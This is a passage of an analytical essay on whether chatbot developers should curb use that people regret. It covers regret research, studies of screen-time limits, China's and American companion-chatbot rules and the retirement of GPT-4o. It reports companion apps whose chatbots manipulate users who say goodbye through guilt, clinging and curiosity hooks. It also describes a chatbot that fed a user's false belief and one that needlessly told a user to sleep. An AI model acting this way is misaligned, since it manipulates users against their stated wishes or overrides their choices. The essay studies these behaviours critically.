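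Sunstein replies mainly that the difficult cases are not typical. He argues that people often have clear aims that they fail to reach, and that many of them admit it. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, 70% agreed. Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, found this unconvincing because the question covered issues of any size in any part of life, and began by telling people that many others had one.

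Sugden would rather count how many people use tools to restrict themselves. He cites a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. Each week, about 3,000 did so, or roughly one in 900 users. A chatbot developer could similarly count how many people turn on quiet hours. A low number would not prove that few people have trouble stopping, because those who need the tool most may never look for it. But people who do use it have shown what they want by their own actions, so nobody has to infer it.

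Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how much later approval should count. In one of Sunstein's examples, Thomas is unsure about an operation and agrees to it because his doctor emphasises the benefits. If she had emphasised the risks, he would have refused and been just as content. Sugden replies that Thomas may not stay content. Shortly before the operation, he might read a website that focuses on the risks and wish he had refused. A user who is happy with short conversations could change her mind just as easily after a friend tells her about a long one.

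### Whether a developer could know enough

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a different objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). They argue that even if people have true preferences, a planner trying to help people satisfy them would also need to know how large each person's bias is, what the person already does to compensate for it, how different biases interact, and how people will react to the help.

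All of this applies to chatbots. Suppose a man knows that he stays up too late and has started charging his phone in the kitchen. If the developer makes his conversations shorter, it corrects a problem he has already dealt with. He might also come to rely on the chatbot to stop him, leave the phone by his bed again, and spend the time on something worse. Biases can also cancel out. A woman who finds it hard to stop chatting but is too strict with herself about leisure might spend about the right amount of time with the chatbot. If the developer fixed only her trouble with stopping, she would spend too little.

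Even if a developer's classifier correctly predicted every session that users would regret, the developer might still not know whether shortening those sessions would help.

Sunstein's best answer is that people can ignore a nudge that doesn't suit them. In *Misconceptions about nudges*, he uses this point against critics who say that nudges insult people's agency. He argues that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and that many, such as calorie labels and warnings, give people information that helps them choose well. A man who has already put his phone in the kitchen loses nothing if a reminder appears on it. This is a good defence of reminders and of limits that people can switch off, but a poor one of changes to a model that everyone has to use, because nobody can decline those changes.

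Rizzo and Whitman's objection doesn't give developers a reason to go back to maximising engagement. A developer that makes its chatbot harder to leave also changes people's behaviour without knowing what they want, and has usually made less effort to find out than one that discounts regretted use.

### When the chatbot resists a goodbye

People on different sides of these arguments should find it easier to agree about use that the product itself pressures people into. The best evidence of such pressure comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye.

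The researchers first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell such as "ttyl", and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. The researchers then audited six popular companion apps, collecting 200 farewells from each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply.

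Two people coded the answers and classed 37.4% of those across five of the apps as manipulative (the paper's abstract gives 43%). The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is run as a public benefit corporation and aims to improve well-being, gave no manipulative answers.

To test whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

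| Jessie's reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
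| Protests that it is too early | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it needs the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, and another 3.2% simply ignored the goodbye, which the experiments did not test.

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The most effective was the hint, in which Jessie said "before you go, I want to say one more thing". In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well whether they had been talking for five minutes or fifteen.

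Enjoyment did not seem to be why people stayed. After the hint, they stayed mainly out of curiosity. With all five tactics, anger helped to explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that they sent short, angry replies. One person asked, "Are you threatening me?" Guilt did not help to explain either result, perhaps because people had known the chatbot for only about 15 minutes. Participants rated these feelings only after they had finished, so those who had just argued with Jessie may have remembered being angrier than they were. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. About three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

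These effects are small in absolute terms. The hint added less than a minute and a half, and participants spent some of that time asking what the "one more thing" was. They had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they were tired or had somewhere to be. A companion that used such hints every night might have a larger effect on a user who was fond of it, or the user might learn to ignore them.

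Still, the developer has much less to guess here than with the tired user, because the person has just said that she is leaving. A follower of Mill has no reason to defend the chatbot's plea for her to stay, since removing it doesn't restrict her. Feinberg counts manipulation among the things that make a choice less voluntary. On Shiffrin's account, a developer can refuse to exploit people without distrusting them. In Sunstein's terms, the user has a clear aim and the chatbot is getting in the way. Even the objections of Infante and colleagues and of Rizzo and Whitman are much weaker here, because the developer doesn't have to reconstruct a hidden preference or estimate a bias.

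The agreement has limits. Some people choose a jealous vampire as a companion and would be disappointed if he wished them a calm and peaceful day. For three of the apps, the audit used popular characters, and their fans may have wanted some of the clinging. A developer could let people choose this kind of drama in advance and otherwise have its chatbots accept a goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether this behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else, so it is also unclear how much of it anyone intended. Chai, whose researchers have described training directly on signs of engagement, had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. That is only one comparison, but it suggests that developers can't predict whether a chatbot will try to keep users from leaving just from whether they trained it on engagement.

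A discount based on regret would miss some of these cases. People recognised every tactic as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but the hint, which kept them longest, did not make them any more inclined to quit the app. They hardly minded it. A developer could address this more directly by not counting any time after a user says goodbye. This would exclude a little genuine use, from people who say goodnight and then remember a question, but the developer would not have to predict whether anyone will regret staying.

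Manipulative design can also appear outside farewells. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, reviewed hundreds of deceptive or manipulative designs known from other technologies and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots. Their taxonomy, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, lists possible designs but doesn't measure how common they are. According to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, the researchers also looked at how chatbots get people to keep paying and to hand over data, so not all of the patterns concern time spent.

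### What each argument could justify

Cholbi argues that the case for a paternalistic act depends on how it interferes with a person's judgement as well as on how much good it does. He compares two people who want him to be more frugal. One asks him not to give her a birthday present. The other disables the pop-up advertisements on his computer that feed his compulsive spending. He thinks the second goes further and is more objectionable, even though both mean well. (If the shops themselves had stopped sending the pop-ups, they would merely have stopped pushing him.)

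The arguments about chatbots differ in the same way in how far they let a developer go.

| Argument | Mildest measure it could justify | Strongest measure it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| Adults should run their own lives | Showing people how long they spend | A limit that the user sets |
| The choice is not voluntary enough | Telling the user the time | A short pause that ends when the user confirms |
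| A company should not exploit its users | Giving no weight to minutes after a goodbye | Withdrawing a feature that holds people mainly by pressure |
| People should be better off by their own judgement | A break reminder | A default limit that anyone can switch off |
| There may be no true preference to recover | Offering optional limits | A lock that the user requests and can't undo until it expires |
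| Developers know too little to correct choices | Offering optional limits | A reminder that costs little if it is wrong |
| The measure does more good than harm | A break reminder | A hard cap for everyone |

All of these arguments are compatible with leaving engagement out of training, since a developer can do that without judging anyone's choices. Giving less weight to use that people are predicted to regret fits best with the idea that people should be better off by their own judgement, but even that fit is only partial. Thaler and Sunstein insist that people must be able to opt out, and a user can't opt out of a change to the only model on offer. To meet that standard, a developer would have to keep the older style available as a setting.

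People who distrust paternalism can accept a strict measure if the user has asked for it. A week-long lock on a gambler's account restricts him far more than a break reminder does, but Sugden considers the lock better evidence of what people want because the gambler turned it on himself.

A hard cap that informed adults have not asked for is much harder to defend. Its defenders would have to show that the sleep and time it saved for people like the tired user outweighed what it took from people like the glad one, and that a cap users could switch off would do much less good. Even then, followers of Kant would reject it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that overruling an adult's decision for her own good treats her as a means to that good.

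## Who decides which use counts as regretted

A chatbot might stop responding to a tired user at midnight because he set a limit himself or because the developer set one for him. Outside experts and governments also claim a say in when he should stop using it, and each party knows things the others don't.

| Who decides | What they can see | What they stand to gain | How others can correct them |
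|---|---|---|---|
| The user | How the evening felt and what it replaced, but little of how the product works | Sleep, company, a better evening | He can change his own settings |
| The developer | Logs, conversations and test results for all users, but little of their lives outside the chat | Subscriptions, advertising income, lower computing costs | Users can leave, and researchers can test the product |
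| Outside experts | Research, patients and sample conversations | Influence and reputation | Other experts can disagree, and the company can ignore them |
| The state | Complaints, and whatever companies have to report | Healthier citizens, public approval, control over companies | Courts, voters or public consultation, depending on the country |

### Limits that users set for themselves

The best evidence on whether people want to restrict their own use comes from research on phones. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The economists focused mainly on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but they let a randomly chosen group set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. When someone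 reached a limit, that app closed, and in most cases they couldn't override the limit immediately. Changes to a limit took effect the next day.

People given a tool to limit their time on six apps weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set limits low enough to restrict their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day less on the apps than people without the tool, a drop of 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool.

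Allcott and colleagues also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The offer reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, while it lasted. These participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Heavy use therefore seems to be partly a habit, in which each day's use adds to the next day's. The researchers used both results in an economic model, and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of the time people spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes a day that the limits saved, because the model includes the habit that extra use builds over time.

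These figures show what people wanted in advance, whereas regret comes afterwards. The two probably overlap a lot, since Ahmed and colleagues found that people regretted sessions that ran longer than they had intended. People with limits also said their use was closer to their ideal and they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones.

People differed widely, though. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief about the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes a day for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. If a developer treated 31% of everyone's time as regretted, it would discount far too much for some users and far too little for others. Limits that people choose for themselves avoid this problem.

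How a company offers the tool also affects whether people use it. According to the brief, 89% of those who could set limits did so after researchers walked them through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, but people rarely use the similar tools already on their phones, partly because companies hide them in settings menus. Low use of a hidden setting is therefore weak evidence that everyone else is content.

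Users can also misjudge themselves. Participants without limits repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. The average error was only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, but people who don't expect to overuse an app have no reason to set a limit. The sample may also be unusual, because the participants had all answered an advertisement for a study and it took place early in the pandemic. Adjusting the sample to look more like the American population made the estimated self-control problems larger.

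Allcott and colleagues tried several versions of the limit. Some people could override it immediately, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others could not override it at all. A delay leaves the choice with the user but moves it away from the moment of temptation. A tired user deciding at midnight whether to chat at 12:20 may choose more as he would have that morning. In June 2026 the researchers were still analysing how these versions compared.

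The brief also proposes distinguishing addictive features from merely engaging ones by whether people choosing in advance would rather not have them, even though they use them when they are there. A chatbot developer could ask users in the morning whether they want replies that night to end with tempting questions. The developer could then follow the users' own decision instead of predicting which conversations they will regret.

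### Users who try to steer the algorithm

A user who never opens the settings can still influence a chatbot through what she answers and what she ignores. If the developer trains it on engagement, she could in principle teach it what she wants by ignoring everything else. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out mathematically when this is worth the user's effort.

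In Shirali's adaptation of the Kleinberg model, a user's system 2 decides whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, and system 1 then determines how long she stays. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement and can offer two kinds of content, *a* and *b*. Everyone spends longer on *a*, but some users get more value from *b*. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by affirming what they say, even when this delays their progress.

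Suppose affirming conversations keep a woman talking for 40 minutes each, and more useful ones for 10. If she accepts both, the algorithm gets more engagement by offering the affirming ones. That changes only if she turns down more than three-quarters of them, because a quarter of 40 minutes is 10.

Turning them down costs her something, because she gets some value from affirmation too. Say an affirming conversation is worth 8 to her and a useful one is worth 10. In the hard case, most other users prefer *a*, so the algorithm offers it until she shows that she is different. She can refuse once, get nothing that time, and receive *b* from then on. Or she can keep accepting *a*. If γ is the weight that she gives to each conversation relative to the one before it, refusing is better when:

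10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

So γ must be above 0.8. Shirali turns this into a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of conversations that she takes into account. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the values of the two kinds of content to her, the general condition is:

Horizon > *r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

In the example, she needs a horizon of more than 5. If affirmation were worth 9.5 to her, she would need a horizon of more than 20, because she would gain so little each time from the switch. Users with shorter horizons accept *a* every time, so the algorithm never learns that they would be better off with *b*. Shirali calls the value they miss "regret", although they may never feel sorry about it. This loss stops growing for far-sighted users once they have steered the algorithm, but it keeps growing for the others.

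Shirali then adds a button that lets the user signal disinterest at a small cost in effort, *c*. She can press it and still accept some of the affirming conversations, so she gives up less while she makes her preference known. If *k* is the length of a useful conversation divided by the length of an affirming one, the condition becomes:

Horizon > (*r*(*b*) − *k* × *r*(*a*) + *c*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

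In the example, *k* is 10/40, or 0.25. If pressing the button lowers her utility by 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 to 4.25. If affirming conversations lasted only 12.5 minutes, *k* would be 0.8 and the required horizon would fall much further, to about 2. The formula implies that the button helps least when the tempting content keeps people much longer than the useful content, which is when they most need help.

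A chatbot could have a button marked "This kept me longer than I wanted". It would take a second to press and would give the developer information that session length doesn't provide.

Shirali has proved these results but not tested them on people. The users in the model know exactly how much they get from each kind of content, and the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. Someone who mistakes affirmation for progress would not know when to press the button. The developer also has to weigh the presses against the extra minutes of use. Still, the model gives a good reason not to treat engagement as a sign of how users want a chatbot to behave, because short-sighted users would engage with what they later wish they had avoided.

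### What developers say they measure

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. This standard is sensible for someone who wants to understand a lab result, but less useful for the glad user, who came to talk and has done so whenever she leaves. OpenAI also tracks return visits, but these don't distinguish her from the tired user. The promise about "non-beneficial time-on-site" in the company's commentary on its Model Spec leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial.

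In the August statement, OpenAI also says it tests itself by asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. This test relies on the judgement of a caring relative, which may differ from the user's own. A mother might be reassured that her adult son had stopped chatting at eleven, while he might have preferred to stay until one. OpenAI is more reluctant to decide for people within conversations. It says ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave her boyfriend rather than give her the answer.

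Anthropic's constitution for Claude says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while making clear that having other good sources of support matters. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, so Claude has to judge, often from a single conversation, whether this particular person would endorse it.

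OpenAI's statement mostly concerns what the company measures across its users, while Anthropic, in its constitution, asks the chatbot to judge each case. A chatbot can take account of what someone says about herself, so if the nurse explains that 3 a.m. is the middle of her evening, Claude can stop suggesting sleep. But it can also judge badly, as it did when it told a user to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning. Anthropic also trains Claude's judgement, so the company still influences the decision indirectly. Neither document explains how the company would find out which conversations people later regret.

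### The conflict of interest

A developer that decides which use counts as regretted may be deciding which part of its income to give up. This is clearest with advertising, because longer conversations leave more room for advertisements. When OpenAI announced plans to test advertisements, it also promised not to optimise for time spent.

Subscriptions make the conflict less direct, because the tired user might cancel once he realises what he loses by spending his evenings on the chatbot. But people can pay for years for something they wish they didn't use, as many smokers do.

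A company can also gain from reducing use. On a flat monthly plan, someone who chats for three hours a day pays the same as someone who chats for ten minutes but costs more to serve. A developer short of computing power could limit long conversations and say it was protecting people from use they would regret. So outsiders have reason to question companies that discount use as regretted, as well as those that don't.

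Outsiders can test how the product behaves. Common Sense Media counted ChatGPT's break reminders, and De Freitas and colleagues recorded how companion apps responded when users said goodbye. But outsiders can't see what a company rewards in training, why one version beat another in an A/B test, or how many surveyed users said they wished they had stopped earlier. If a new version of ChatGPT lengthened conversations, OpenAI might have chosen it for that reason, or it might have chosen it for better answers, with longer conversations as a side effect. OpenAI could make its promise easier to check by publishing the measures it uses to choose between versions and letting an independent auditor read the records of those choices.

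Lawsuits can reveal some of this, but only after people say they have been harmed. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their social media platforms and awarded $6 million. Allcott and colleagues note that, out of thousands of cases about social media addiction, this was the first to reach trial.

### What outside experts can judge

OpenAI has consulted more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, including psychiatrists, paediatricians and general practitioners. They helped it write scoring guides for long and complex conversations. In August 2025 the company announced an advisory group of specialists in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction.

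Clinicians are well placed to judge whether a reply would help or harm someone in distress. They can also recognise harm that the user doesn't see. The woman who broke with her brother because of a false belief will not complain about the chatbot that encouraged her, but a psychiatrist reading the conversation might notice that the chatbot never asked for the brother's side.

Clinicians know much less about whether the glad user's evenings are a good use of her time, because that depends on what she values, which medical training doesn't reveal. They also tend to meet people whose use has caused problems. A doctor who has treated ten patients for exhaustion after late-night chatting has probably met very few people who do the same and feel fine.

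Advisers have less to gain from engagement than the company does, but the company usually picks them and decides what data they see. OpenAI says its advisory group helps ensure that its approach reflects the latest research and best practice. The company's advisers opposed its planned adult mode, but OpenAI's description of their role does not mention any power to stop a release.

Experts have a more formal role in China. Under AI ethics rules from spring 2026, companies must set up committees that review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, aisafetychina reports that a company can send its reviews to an outside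 service centre, but the same centre can't do both reviews of a project. This makes reviewers more independent than an advisory group, though it still doesn't show them what individual users want.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China has gone furthest in regulating dependence on chatbots. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July. The rules apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style and provide continuing emotional interaction. They exempt customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction.

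Some products will be hard to classify under China's AI companion rules. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* gives the example of a writing assistant that turns into a confidant. If a user talks to a general assistant about her day every night and is glad she does, it is unclear whether the rules cover those conversations.

The rules require providers to remind every user about the time after each two hours of continuous use. If a provider discovers that someone shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must also display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that the content comes from AI. Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) both describe the two-hour reminder as applying only to people who show signs of dependence. But the complete Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*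 (2026), puts the two duties in separate sentences, and the sentence about two hours does not mention dependence. The difference matters because a provider can time the two-hour reminder with a clock, without having to make a judgement about the user as it must for the AI notice.

Article 8 of the rules also bans providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. Under Article 10, they may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence.

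It is not entirely clear when a provider breaks Article 8. Just Security treats damage to relationships as a separate ground for a violation, but the Chinese sentence, reproduced in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), can also mean that the dependence has to damage the user's relationships. On that reading, Article 8 might not protect a man who has no close relationships left. Article 10 would still cover him, but it concerns the provider's aims, and a company that trained its chatbot on return visits could say its aim was usefulness.

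China's rules on AI companion bots do not explicitly forbid training on engagement. But Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, told Xinhua that he expects them to encourage companies to shift their focus away from maximising engagement (*China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026).

Article 19 is much more precise. If a user asks to leave by voice, keyword or an on-screen control, the provider has to stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This appears to rule out many of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found, and no official has to decide whether the user would have regretted staying.

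Another provision generally requires providers to get separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. This could affect discounting, because a developer would probably have to ask users before training a model to recognize regret from their most intimate chats.

The protections for minors are stricter. Providers may not offer them virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships, and children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must try to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and restrict spending. The rules for older people require guidance on healthy use and clear warnings but contain no comparable ban.

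### Who has to find the dependent users

In China, the provider has to recognise dependence. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* reported that a draft from December 2025 would have required companies to assess users' emotional states and how dependent they were. The final rules require providers to be able to warn of excessive dependence, but a provider has to show someone a notice only when it "discovers" the signs. The rules don't define dependence or set a threshold for it, so a company that looks less carefully may have fewer people to warn.

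Regulators also have limited information about which use people regret. Providers must file a safety assessment when they launch a service or when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages, but Just Security points out that dependence is not a separate category. Long hours may lead an official to ask questions, but the official can't tell from them whether users are glad of that time or regret it, any more than the company can from its logs.

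The fines are small for a large company. They go up to 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. But the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which is a much bigger threat.

That threat may help to explain why companies removed the personas that users had created. ByteDance's Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had about 166 million. When the rules took effect, both companies discontinued the personas, with about ten days' notice. Tencent had already removed them from its chatbot on 30 June. Some users had modelled a persona on a dead parent or partner. Others had talked to one daily for two years and thought of it as a lover. On social media, some of these users mourned and others were angry, while some parents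 of young children were relieved.

The rules did not require companies to withdraw the feature from adults. They told companies to avoid inducing dependence and to warn people who showed signs of it, but the companies withdrew the feature from everyone. For a company with a popular general assistant, that may have been easier than finding out which users were dependent. ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. According to Sixth Tone, the companies behind several other chatbots reported an influx of new users, so many people may have continued the same habits on another app.

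### American law

California's SB 243, signed in 2025, leaves adults almost entirely free to decide how much they use a companion chatbot. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI whenever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have protocols to keep it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. For users they know are minors, operators must also provide a break reminder every three hours and protection from sexually explicit material. New York's law on AI companions also focuses on suicide. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer.

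| | China's rules | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Every two hours for all users | Every three hours for known minors |
| Inducing dependence | Forbidden at any age | No general ban |
| Who must detect dependence | The provider, which must then show a notice | Nobody |
| Virtual partners for minors | Forbidden | Allowed, with protection from explicit material |
| Main enforcement | Safety filings, official reviews, fines and suspension | Lawsuits and penalties after the fact |

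Two later laws, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, take effect on 1 January 2027 and also deal with suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation. For minors, they add restrictions on manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. Adults who receive such messages have no equivalent protection. Just Security finds no American statute for adults that resembles China's ban on inducing dependence. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots, but nearly a year later this had not led to a rule or an enforcement action.

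American politicians have considered going further with social media. A 2019 Senate bill would have required companies to limit each user, including adults, to 30 minutes a day by default.

辛 (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, a comparison based on the Chinese draft, that American law lets people decide how close they want to be to an AI and bear the consequences, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. Mill would have much preferred the American position, at least for adults.

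*Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a longer report led by the same researcher, questions whether that position still makes sense. A warning at the start of a relationship relies on the user remaining able to judge the relationship. Xin and colleagues argue that companion chatbots can gradually weaken that ability, so protection has to continue throughout and include some friction. They also attribute the narrowness of the American laws partly to existing law and bargaining with the industry, so the laws may not reflect a considered view about autonomy.

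The argument that users are not competent to judge their own use is plausible for someone who has tried repeatedly to stop and failed, but less convincing for everyone else. In the phone experiment, most people given the chance to set limits used it, which suggests that they could still judge their own habits well enough to act on them. Many others did not want to cut down. A law that presumed all of these people incompetent would be wrong about many of them.

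China's special protections also depend mainly on age. A lonely man of 40 gets the same general safeguards as anyone else, however badly he is coping. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and proposes adding mental state. That would direct more help to people like him, but a company would first have to find out about his mental health, and he might not want it to know.

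A government that defines unhealthy attachment can also have other purposes. Article 8 of the Chinese rules protects users from manipulation, but it also bans content that violates "socialist core values". Officials can correct some mistakes before a law takes effect. Between the draft and the final version, the Chinese authorities narrowed the range of services covered and dropped a requirement for a human to take over conversations in high-risk situations, as aisafetychina describes. Correcting a mistake afterwards is slower, and a user whose companion disappeared in July can't get it back by changing a setting.

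### Whether limits could make people lonelier

A common objection to these rules is that people who rely on a chatbot for company may have little else, as the users who mourned their personas illustrate. In a TechRadar interview about whether other countries should restrict AI companions as China has, a therapist said that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful". China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half live without their children at home. Just Security cites research in which even brief exchanges with a chatbot eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults.

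On the other side, participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. But most of them had used AI mainly for productivity, and many presumably had colleagues or friends to turn to. A widow who talks to a companion chatbot because nobody visits her might respond differently.

The objection is much stronger against some measures than others. The widow loses very little if her chatbot mentions after two hours how long she has been talking, and nothing if it lets her leave when she says goodnight. But if the company deletes the companion, she may lose the only conversation she has that day. China's rules encourage companionship services for older people, so the objection applies more to how the largest companies responded than to the rules themselves.

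The notice for dependent users is harder to defend. Liu Xiaochun, a law professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that people who confuse a virtual bond with a real one should be reminded that they are talking to a machine and encouraged to spend more time with friends and family. That is reasonable advice for someone who neglects them. But the widow already knows that her companion is a machine, and the notice would not give her anyone else to talk to.

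## Ordinary adults

The presumption that people may choose for themselves is strongest for adults who are managing their lives and not in crisis. Two disputes over ChatGPT have tested the limits of this presumption. In the first, OpenAI removed a model that some adults had grown attached to. In the second, it promised adults erotic conversations and then withheld them.

### The removal of GPT-4o

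OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, as Wu calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users with little warning. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT on 29 January 2026 and retired the model on 13 February.

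When OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement, it explained that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. By January the company thought it had dealt with both complaints. Its newer models had more personality, and users could adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

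The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users could not choose it and subscribers had to select it in place of the default. Even 0.1% is a lot of people, at 100,000 for every 100 million ChatGPT users.

None of these reasons is paternalistic, because OpenAI did not say that GPT-4o was bad for its users. But Wu notes that OpenAI, in describing its safety work, had earlier listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4o. The company therefore saw some of the attachment to GPT-4o as a problem and tried to correct it in GPT-5. This may have made it more willing to retire GPT-4o, though nothing in the January announcement shows that it did.

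A change between the two removals fits the definition of paternalism better. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected. A subscriber who picked GPT-4o to talk about his divorce might find a different model answering him halfway through. OpenAI would be overriding a choice it had offered him, apparently for his own good.

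### Whether users can demand that a product continue

Mill's principle forbids compelling adults for their own good, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep supplying what they like. A publisher may let a novel go out of print even if a few readers love it. On this view, GPT-4o's users had a good complaint about the switching and a much weaker one about the model's retirement.

Many of them disagreed. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants better than the child does.

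The comparison with a novel is imperfect because a reader keeps her old copy, whereas someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year was left with only transcripts. Lai also argues that a company that deliberately cultivates companion-like personas takes on duties about how users' relationships with them end. It is unclear how much of users' attachment to GPT-4o OpenAI intended, but the company knew about the attachment by August 2025 at the latest.

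These points support a duty to shut the model down decently more than a duty to keep it running forever. Similarly, a landlord can usually end a tenancy but has to give the tenant time to move.

### Endorsement, dependence and anger

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One person had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Others mourned named companions. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and another wished for a chance to say goodbye to Hugh.

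In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of those in Japanese and 38% of those in English. Naito attributes the difference to culture. The sample was small and nearly all from one site, so the difference could also reflect who posts there in each language.

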